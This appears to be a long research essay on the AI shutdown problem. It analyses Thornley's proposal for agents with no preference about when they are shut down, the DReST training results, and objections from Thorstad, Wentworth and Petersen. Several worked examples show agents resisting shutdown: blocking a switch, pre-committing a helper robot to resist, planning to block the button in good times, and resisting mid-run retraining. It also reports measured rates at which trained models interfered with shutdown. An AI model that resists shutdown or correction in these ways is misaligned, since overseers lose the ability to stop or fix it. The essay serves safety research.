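Thornley illustrates the third condition with an ice-cream shop that spins a wheel to choose your free flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours on the wheel, you won't pay the owner a dollar to bias it. He adds that training should encourage this behaviour, since a coffee-fetching robot that bribed the barista to hand over the left cup instead of an identical right one would be wasting its user's money.

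The proposal depends heavily on this condition, and a preference gap doesn't guarantee it. Consider the earlier agent with two fixed utility functions, one favouring early shutdown and the other late. If it could make late shutdown more likely by accepting a small loss, doing so would rank higher on one function and lower on the other, so the agent would have a preference gap between accepting and refusing. Under Thornley's definition, it would then choose randomly and sometimes accept, whereas his agent must always refuse. So even if evidence can't close the gap between two definite shutdown times, the designer still needs the agent to obey the rule against accepting losses to shift the probabilities of those times.

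Neutrality, which resembles a condition that Thornley earlier called Timestep Dominance, doesn't apply when one option is better for a short run and the other for a long run. Neutrality+ covers those cases. In rough terms, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different shutdown times. If X and Y have the same finite set of possible lengths, it chooses X over Y whenever

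Σₗ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σₗ uₗ(Yₗ)

Here Xₗ is what X gives the agent if the run has length l, and uₗ is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option being evaluated. The Neutrality+ agent leaves these probabilities out, even if it knows them exactly.

To derive Neutrality+ from Neutrality, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. He also assumes that its preferences are transitive, and that when two lotteries give each length the same probability, mixing both with a third doesn't create or remove indifference between them.

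Finally, the sum needs a common scale, so that a unit of utility in a short run is comparable with a unit in a long one. Thornley suggests setting this scale through training, using two lotteries that each give equal chances of a short run and a long run. One pays $1 only if the run is short, and the other pays $1 only if it is long. If the designer trains the agent to be indifferent between them, a dollar counts the same in runs of either length. Other scales would make the agent behave as if a short run were, say, half as likely as a long one. Whatever the scale, the agent acts as if nothing it does could change the odds of a short or long run.

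### Allowing or resisting shutdown

Suppose an agent can either allow shutdown, which gives a 90% chance of a short run, or resist, which cuts that chance to 10%. Resisting uses resources worth 0.1 to the agent, whether the run is short or long. The second pair of rows shows the same choice after the agent learns that long runs are worth far more than it thought.

| Option | Chance of a short run | Value of a short run | Value of a long run | Expected value | Neutrality+ total |
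|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 3 | 10 | 3.7 | 13 |
| Resist | 10% | 2.9 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Allow, after learning | 90% | 3 | 100 | 12.7 | 103 |
| Resist, after learning | 10% | 2.9 | 99.9 | 90.2 | 102.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown in both cases, and what it learns raises its gain from resisting from 5.5 to 77.5. The Neutrality+ agent allows shutdown in both cases, by the same margin of 0.2. It compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs, and resisting is 0.1 worse in each comparison. Learning that long runs are more valuable doesn't change its choice, because that improves both options equally. Learning how likely people are to press the switch doesn't change its choice either. For Rob, by contrast, almost any evidence about what Alice wanted could change the value of leaving the decision to her.

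The result depends on the assumption that resisting shutdown is worse for the agent than not resisting at one or more trajectory lengths, and better at none. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. People can also make resisting worse for the agent, for instance by refusing to trade with agents that resist. Training the agent to dislike resisting would help too, even if the dislike were weak and inconsistent.

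But the agent with the boxes gained from blocking the switch. Stacking them in the corridor is better by 0.1 whether it shuts down early or late, so a Neutrality+ agent would do it even if someone were almost certain to come. In this case it is less cautious than the agent with two opposed functions, which had no preference when the chance of someone coming was 30%.

Thornley discusses a similar case, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button. He calls this accidental resistance because the agent would have left the button alone if it had been somewhere else. He recommends having several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. That should deal with boxes in a corridor, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose ordinary work transforms its surroundings.

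### When evidence can still lead to resistance

Evidence can also matter if the agent would learn something from surviving. In one of Thornley's examples, allowing shutdown gives an agent 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one. Resisting gives it none in a short run but 10 in a long one, because an agent that resists and survives has learned that it is powerful enough to make many more. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, but with equal scales Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4.

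Thornley expects such cases to be rare. Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent keep running. An agent that survives after a feeble attempt to resist has better evidence of its power than one that tried hard. The agent would therefore prefer a feeble attempt, which in his example raises the chance of a long run only from 10% to 10.01%. As the agent becomes surer of its power, surviving gives it less new evidence. Learning therefore weakens this motive to resist, which is the opposite of its effect in the off-switch game.

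A harder problem arises when the agent expects news about its rewards and can prepare for it. Thornley adapts an example from Soares and colleagues that involves a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will certainly run for a long time but earn nothing more. If it lands the other way, people will probably shut the agent down early, but running for a long time would earn it another $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only in the second case.

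| Outcome | Chance without the robot | Chance with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Long run, $2 in total | 50% | 50% |
| Short run, $2 in total | 40% | 10% |
| Long run, $5 in total | 10% | 40% |

A short run is worth $2 with or without the robot. But the robot makes a larger share of the long runs lucrative, so their average value rises from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot, even though it doesn't care about having more long runs as such.

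This reason disappears if the agent waits until after the toss. It then knows what a long run would earn, and resisting would only reduce what it earns at each run length. So it never wants to resist after seeing the result, but it may want to commit itself before the toss. Arbital's agent similarly resisted because of what it expected to learn.

Thornley doubts this would cause much trouble in practice, because the agent has to find a way to bind itself or a helper, and doing so uses resources. But in this example, with equal scales, the agent builds the robot unless doing so lowers its earnings by more than about $0.42 at each length, which is a fairly large loss.

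### What the agent gives up

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown can still plan ahead. Suppose it can either take $1 now or invest, which earns nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Investing scores 0 for a short run and 3 for a long one, while taking the $1 scores 1 for each. With equal scales, a Neutrality+ agent therefore invests.

An agent with no preference about when it shuts down can also try to avoid damage. In Thornley's definition, shutdown means receiving a particular signal, so a rubbish-collecting robot that a car has wrecked hasn't shut down. If the robot crosses a busy road immediately, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units of value before its scheduled shutdown or being wrecked and collecting none, an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it collects 3. Shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, so the robot chooses the higher average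 and waits.

The agent is reckless, however, about actions that might get it switched off. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Either way it would earn another $100 if it kept running, but the honest agent has a 99% chance of doing so and the thief only 1%. Honest work therefore earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more for any given shutdown time.

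*Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes this its main objection to the proposal. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring how not paying affects his chance of going to jail. Thorstad also points out that an agent with more time can often do more good. In a simple game, a POST agent will choose randomly between a short run that collects one coin and a long run that collects a hundred. Designers can make the loss from choosing the short run as large as they like by adding coins to the long one.

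In that game, the agent can choose how long its run lasts. If it picks each of two lengths half the time, it still collects on average at least half of what the best run would. Deployed agents will usually be able only to change the odds of each length, and then nearly all of the value can be lost, as when the user got $3 instead of $100.

Thornley's paper came out before Thorstad's, but it considers much the same comparison. Its example is a driver who refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car from vandals. The driver is making a mistake because he would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep his money and have a broken one. A POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. That answers the objection that the agent's reasoning is muddled, but the user does have a preference between the two, and she is still $97 worse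 off.

On the user's loss, Thornley argues that any imperfectly aligned agent will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down and retrain it. If retraining makes the agent value theft $2 less, working becomes better at every length, so the agent works. This answer is reasonable for harms that people can repair, though they have to notice each one first.

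Retraining of this kind can't make the agent value extra running time for its own sake, because that would be a preference between lengths. People can often give the agent more time by leaving it on, but not if a rival is about to shut it down, and the agent won't give up anything to stop him. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents without such a design are to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is weak.

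### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley's main argument for accepting this drawback is that POST should be easier to train than good values or a dislike of resisting. Whether an action counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids shutdown by doing good work. The length of a run is much easier to check, so designers can reward the right behaviour accurately.

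Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, won't produce the random choices that POST requires. In the standard setting, where the agent can always tell which state it is in, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore use a different reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times without being able to remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns it

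λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is how many lengths are available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m means that a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out equally rewarding. The first factor then penalises repetition. With λ at 0.8 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row would multiply its next reward by 0.64 if it chose the long run again and by about 1.56 if it switched. Since it can't remember its choices, it can't take turns, and its best policy is to pick each length half the time and collect as much as possible in whichever it picks.

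The 2025 experiments used simple agents that collected coins in gridworlds, which are small maps made of squares. The agents learned to choose randomly between different lengths of time before shutdown and to pursue coins effectively within each.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to neural networks and to maps the agents had not seen in training. Each map had a button that delayed shutdown. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. They scored neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each equally often. They scored usefulness by the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

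| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Entropy is a generous measure, since an agent that picks one of two lengths 79% of the time still scores about 0.74. The higher usefulness surprised the researchers, who suggest that random choices stop the agents from fitting the training maps too closely. This result doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because the usefulness score doesn't count coins the agent missed by choosing a shorter run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

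They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse option. All the coins in these prompts were worth more than any in training, so the prompts were a mild test of whether the model would still choose randomly between long and short runs when the rewards changed.

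These results concern choices between definite lengths, whereas the argument for safety concerns choices that change the odds of each length. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether training on the first kind of choice carries over to the second. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo, where the model chose between definite lengths. They then gave the models 500 prompts where the model could change the odds. In one, the model is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 60% chance of being shut down early with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of being shut down late with a score of 9. It can spend time to cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but its scores would then be 3 and 8. An ordinary maximiser would do this because it raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, while an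 agent that satisfies Neutrality would not, because it lowers the score at each length.

| Model | Average probability of interfering | Prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 23% | 0% |

This is encouraging, because nobody had trained the models on gambles like these, and the change went in the direction Thornley predicted. But Neutrality requires an agent never to interfere in such cases. If the trained Qwen picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities, it would still interfere about three times in ten. In the earlier experiment, Llama-3.2-3B could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. Its rate of doing so was 47% after DReST training, compared with 91% after training with an ordinary reward.

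The later experiment also compares the trained models with untrained ones rather than with models given the same amount of training under an ordinary reward, so some of the improvement may come from training in general. On control prompts, Qwen leaned towards interfering when it improved the score at each length, as it should, and was nearly indifferent when interfering carried no penalty. Llama was reluctant to interfere even when doing so improved the score at both lengths, so it may have learned something closer to a rule against changing the shutdown time.

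All of these prompts state the probabilities and scores outright, and none gives the model a real switch. The researchers plan to try more complex agents and environments, and to test the assumption behind the approach, that POST holds up better in new situations than other safety training.

### Acceptance without deference

A POST agent leaves the switch alone because resisting would use up resources and change only the timing of shutdown, about which it has no preference. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, accepts shutdown because it can learn from Alice's decision. A POST agent would behave the same way if a faulty circuit controlled the switch.

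So the agent doesn't need to respect people's judgment, or even to have good aims. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips, and his argument that it would allow shutdown still holds. This is an advantage in a safeguard against learning the wrong objective. Carey's robot ignored orders because its faulty formula made the risky path look valuable, but the size of that value wouldn't matter to an agent that compared only runs of the same length.

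It also means that people get less from the agent than they would from corrigibility in Soares and colleagues' sense. Thornley aims only at an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. If its shutdown switch broke, and repairing it would lower its task performance by 0.1 at each trajectory length, a neutral agent would leave it broken, because a working switch changes only the odds of early shutdown. POST also gives an agent no reason to ask before it acts, so a paperclip maker that satisfied POST could do a great deal of damage before anyone reached the switch.

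A designer could combine the two approaches, since POST doesn't restrict the agent's preferences among runs of the same length. Rob could be unsure whether Alice wants the hotel, and ask her because asking is better at each length, while having no preference about when she switches it off. As Rob learned her tastes, it would stop asking about hotels, but that knowledge would give it no reason to give anything up to keep her from using the switch.

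## Can a fixed lack of preference erode in other ways?

Evidence can't remove a lack of preference that comes from an agent's tastes, because conditionalization changes only the agent's probabilities. But the agent could still come to treat the timing of its shutdown differently as it makes plans, as developers retrain it, or, if it is capable enough, as it reflects on why it lacks a preference. Training may also have produced an agent that only appears to lack one.

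### Choices that punish a gap

Suppose a POST agent, which has no preference between runs of different lengths, can take a long run that earns $2. If it declines, it must choose between a short run that earns $2 and a long run that earns $1. An agent that chooses at random each time gets the $1 long run a quarter of the time, although it could have had the $2 long run, which it prefers.

The agent can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down. Once it has declined $2 for a long run, it refuses $1 for a long run and always takes the short one. It now behaves as if it preferred the short run to the $1 long run, a preference it didn't start with. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this trammelling, meaning that repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent is willing to pick. If we swap the lengths in the example, the agent behaves as if it preferred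 a longer run.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to complete them. They picture themselves as a committee choosing pizza, where either member can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Anchovy is Lorell's favorite of the three and Wentworth's least favorite, so Wentworth vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and are offered only those two swaps, they are stuck with it.

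A contract would help them both. Suppose they expect 20 chances a year to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth promises to accept all 20, and Lorell promises to accept half of the 40. They then eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 nights. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences could make this bargain with itself, by committing in advance or by rewriting its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences can't keep an agent shutdownable unless someone finds a way around the argument. They acknowledge weak points in it, including that the committee is short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it signs the contract.

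In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that its argument covers only one way of choosing, in which the agent never looks ahead and turns down any swap that one of its utility functions ranks lower. Other rules avoid bad sequences of choices without filling in the missing preferences. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans, rules out any plan to which it prefers another, and breaks ties by ruling out plans that were worse than something it could have had earlier. He proves that such an agent never follows a plan when it prefers another available plan, even under uncertainty.

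He also proves limits on how far trammelling can go when an agent discovers choices it hadn't foreseen. If those choices only lead to options it already knew about, its choice among the acceptable options stays open. If new options appear, at least one option stays open for each group of options the agent can compare with one another. For a POST agent, options with the same run length form such a group, so the agent never ends up with a general preference for later shutdown. However, these theorems exclude chance events, which are a large part of any realistic choice about shutdown.

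For the case where the agent knows its future choices, Petersen gives a conceptual argument rather than a theorem. He compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. In the comments, Wentworth answers that this "frontloads all the trammelling". If the agent happens to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, it may then make sure that nobody does. Petersen replies that Thornley's other conditions are there to prevent this, but he had not yet worked out formally how an agent satisfying all of them would behave.

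### Trading one shutdown for another

Wentworth's more specific worry is that the agent might cause shutdown in some situations and prevent it in others. Suppose an agent will soon learn whether business is good or bad, and both are equally likely. A long run earns $5 in good times and $1 in bad times, while a short run earns $2 in either. In both cases, there is a 50% chance that people will press the shutdown button early. Before the agent learns how business is going, it can adopt a plan to block the button in good times and press it in bad times.

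| Outcome | Chance if the agent leaves the button alone | Chance under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Long run, earns $5 | 25% | 50% |
| Long run, earns $1 | 25% | 0% |
| Short run, earns $2 | 50% | 50% |

The chance of early shutdown is the same, but people no longer have any control over it. The plan raises the average earnings of a long run from $3 to $5 and leaves those of a short run at $2, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality prefers it. An agent with two opposed utility functions over early and late shutdown also prefers it if both functions count money, because expected earnings rise from $2.50 to $3.50. Petersen's theorems don't rule this plan out, because they guarantee that the agent won't follow a plan when it prefers another, and the agent prefers this plan to leaving the button alone.

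Thornley responds to the trammelling worry by arguing that trammelling can turn a lack of preference into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. If resisting shutdown lowers the agent's score by 0.1 in both short and long runs, the agent already prefers not to resist, so trammelling can't make it prefer to resist. He adds that an agent could acquire a preference between a short run and a long run only by facing a choice between those two definite outcomes. If it later faced gambles in which both were possible, it would have to raise some probabilities from zero, which conditionalization doesn't allow.

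This answers the sequence of choices about $1 and $2 runs well, but not the plan for good and bad times, which the agent prefers from the start. Even if the plan lowered earnings by $0.50 at each length, long runs would still earn more on average than before. With equal scales for short and long runs, a Neutrality+ agent adopts the plan unless it lowers earnings by more than $1 at each length.

The motive disappears once the news arrives, as it did for the agent that built a robot before a coin toss. So the plan is dangerous only if the agent can hold itself to it. But Thornley recommends this ability to make a plan and stick to it, which he calls resolute choice, as protection against bad sequences of choices. Some philosophers think resolute choice is irrational, and he replies that an agent only has to be capable of it. That reply is fair, but an agent that sticks to all its plans would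 carry out this one without a robot to bind it. A designer would have to make the agent resolute about refusing options worse than those it has passed up, and ready to abandon any plan that involves the switch.

Trammelling by itself therefore mostly affects how an observer would describe the agent's preferences. The threat to shutdown comes from plans the agent makes before it learns something, and this threat exists even if the agent's gaps never close.

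### Training can change tastes

Training can change an agent's tastes as well as its beliefs, whereas conditionalization changes only its beliefs. Training adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nothing in the usual procedure keeps tastes separate from beliefs.

A very simple agent has one adjustable number, θ, which sets the odds that it chooses a long run over a short one at e^θ to 1. The agent starts with θ = 0, so it chooses each half the time. Training then rewards long runs with 10 and short runs with 3. If p is the chance of a long run, standard gradient training raises θ in proportion to 7p(1 − p). With a step size of 0.1, the agent chooses the long run more than 95% of the time after 35 updates. An agent with a fixed gap could have learned that long runs earn 10 and short runs earn 3 and still kept choosing at random.

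Further training on ordinary rewards could therefore undo the effects of DReST, the reward that penalises repeated lengths. Developers could also undo them by accident, because adjusting parameters is one of the main ways they give a system new knowledge. Training Cullen and colleagues' agents on ordinary tasks after DReST, without the penalty, would show how durable their random choices are. Language models also learn facts from a conversation while their parameters stay fixed. This is closer to updating beliefs, though nothing guarantees that they do it by conditionalization.

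Developers may also have a reason to remove the gaps on purpose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the loss of performance from technical solutions to the shutdown problem as a "high safety tax", and a company that judges its agents by total earnings would have an incentive to avoid that loss. Wentworth and Lorell make the related point that even if their short-sighted committee never thought of signing a contract, a designer or the training process might complete its preferences for it.

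The agent itself has less reason to drop its gaps. If it rewrote itself to prefer long runs, the new version would spend resources on resisting shutdown. By the agent's present standards, that is worse for runs of every length, so it would rather stay as it is. But it would have a motive to make a narrower change that committed it to something like the plan for good and bad times.

The same standards can give it a reason to resist being changed by others. A POST agent that wants paperclips still prefers more of them in a run of any given length. If developers tried to retrain it mid-run to want staples, POST would not stop it from resisting. They would do better to switch it off first, which works if the agent cares only about what happens before shutdown.

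A change to an agent's parameters can directly threaten shutdown by giving an agent that had no preference about when it is shut down a preference to keep running. Developers therefore need to check that the lack of preference remains after each round of training, including training that has nothing to do with shutdown.

### Treating the gap as ignorance

A capable agent might come to think that it has a preference after all, or ought to have one, and just doesn't know which shutdown time is better. Philosophers disagree about similar cases in people. Suppose you can't decide between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician, and a small pay rise for either wouldn't settle it. Some philosophers think that one career is better for you or they are exactly equal, and you don't know which. Others think that the careers offer goods that have no common measure, so there is nothing further to find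 out.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, take the second view. They say that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and that decision theory should be revised to advise people who have them instead of treating them as irrational. Thornley likewise calls such preferences "mundane", citing the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, but notes that Cian Dorr and colleagues disagree.

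The ignorance view has some trouble explaining why a pay rise might not settle your choice between two careers. If you had a definite probability for each way the careers might turn out, each career would have an expected value, and any rise would break a tie. Ignorance explains your indecision only if your probabilities are imprecise or you can't work out what they imply. In the view's favor, people who finally make up their minds often feel that they have discovered what they wanted all along. And if you still have no preference once you know all the ordinary facts, a defender of the view can still say that you don't know which career is really better.

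A designer doesn't have to settle this, because Thornley defines preference by what the agent does. But it matters whether the agent treats its lack of preference as a question with an answer. Suppose it starts trying to work out how long people want it to run, and thinks "early" and "late" are equally likely. Like the agent that treated its two opposed functions as hypotheses, it will then give things up for whichever shutdown time the evidence favours. It also has a reason to look for that evidence. An answer that is right 90% of the time raises its chance of doing what people want from 50% to 90%. If it values doing what they want at 1 and failing at 0, that answer is worth 0.4 to it.

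If the agent believes people want it shut down late and someone then reaches for the switch, it has to decide whether people have changed their minds or that person is making a mistake. This is the same position as Rob, the robot in the off-switch game, is in. The agent's lack of preference has become a belief that evidence can settle, so the more it has learned about how long people want it to run, the more likely it is to conclude that the person is mistaken.

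A POST agent could be certain that its owner wants it to run for a year and still give up nothing to bring that about. The danger is that the agent treats her wish as a reason to rank one run length above another. A designer makes this more likely by telling the agent to do whatever people want without excluding the length of the run. Of all the ways a gap might erode, this one leads most directly back to deference that weakens with learning, and it could make the agent resist shutdown.

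### How to tell a real gap from an imitation

Training rewards a POST agent for choosing randomly between run lengths, but an agent can choose randomly for other reasons. It might rank a $3 long run and a $2 short run exactly equally, or it might have an ordinary preference but choose noisily. Neither would keep the agent shutdownable, because the tie breaks as soon as one run becomes more valuable, and the noise affects its choices less as the stakes rise.

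Petersen gives a test that separates a gap from a tie. The agent first chooses among a $2 long run, a $3 long run and a $2 short run. An agent with a gap picks either the $3 long run or the short run, and so does an agent with a tie, which ranks those two equally. Petersen then replaces the $2 long run with a $3 short run. The agent with a tie must always take the $3 short run, because it is better than the $2 short run and therefore better than the $3 long run. The agent with a gap will still sometimes take the $3 long run.

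If an agent's choices are noisy, it may take a larger improvement to the long run to reveal a preference. Suppose the odds that an agent picks the long run are e^(d/10), where d is how much more it values the long run. When d is 2, it picks the long run 55% of the time, which could easily look like an even split in a small experiment. When d is 20, it does so 88% of the time. A POST agent should keep choosing randomly however large the improvement.

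Random choice isn't enough, though, because safety depends on how the agent treats the odds of shutdown. Thornley connects the two in his ice-cream example. If you spin a wheel to pick a flavour on a day when you could choose one yourself, it would be strange to bribe the owner to bias the wheel on a day when you have to spin. A tester could look for the same inconsistency in an agent by checking whether it chooses randomly between definite lengths but gives something up to make one of them more likely.

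| Reason for the random choice | If the long run becomes much better | If someone offers to say how long people want it to run | If it can pay for a later shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Always takes the long run | Has no use for the answer | Pays once the long run is better |
| Noisy preference | Nearly always takes the long run | Has no use for the answer | Usually pays if the gain is large |
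| Ignorance of what people want | Takes the long run | Pays for the answer | Pays if "late" seems likelier |
| Gap, with a rule against paying to shift the odds | Still chooses randomly | Won't pay to learn which length is better | Refuses |

One imitation is harder to detect. DReST scores coins as a share of the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so an agent might adopt that share as its goal. It would then be exactly indifferent between the best run of each length, and adding coins to the long run wouldn't change this, because the maximum would rise too. Such an agent passes the tests that use definite run lengths, but it will accept a loss to avoid shutdown if no single action lets it do its best at both lengths.

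Suppose the best possible score is 4 in a short run and 9 in a long one, and the agent has three options.

| Option | Chance of a short run | Score if short | Score if long | Expected share of the best score | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 90% | 2 | 9 | 0.55 | 11 |
| Interfere with the switch | 10% | 1.9 | 8.9 | 0.94 | 10.8 |
| Leave the switch alone and rush the task | 90% | 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 4 |

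The agent that maximises its share interferes with the switch, while the Neutrality+ agent leaves it alone and works normally. The mayor's speech prompt that Cullen and colleagues used can't distinguish the two agents. Both would leave the shutdown time alone, because that gives the best score at both lengths. A prompt with a third option like the one in the table could distinguish them.
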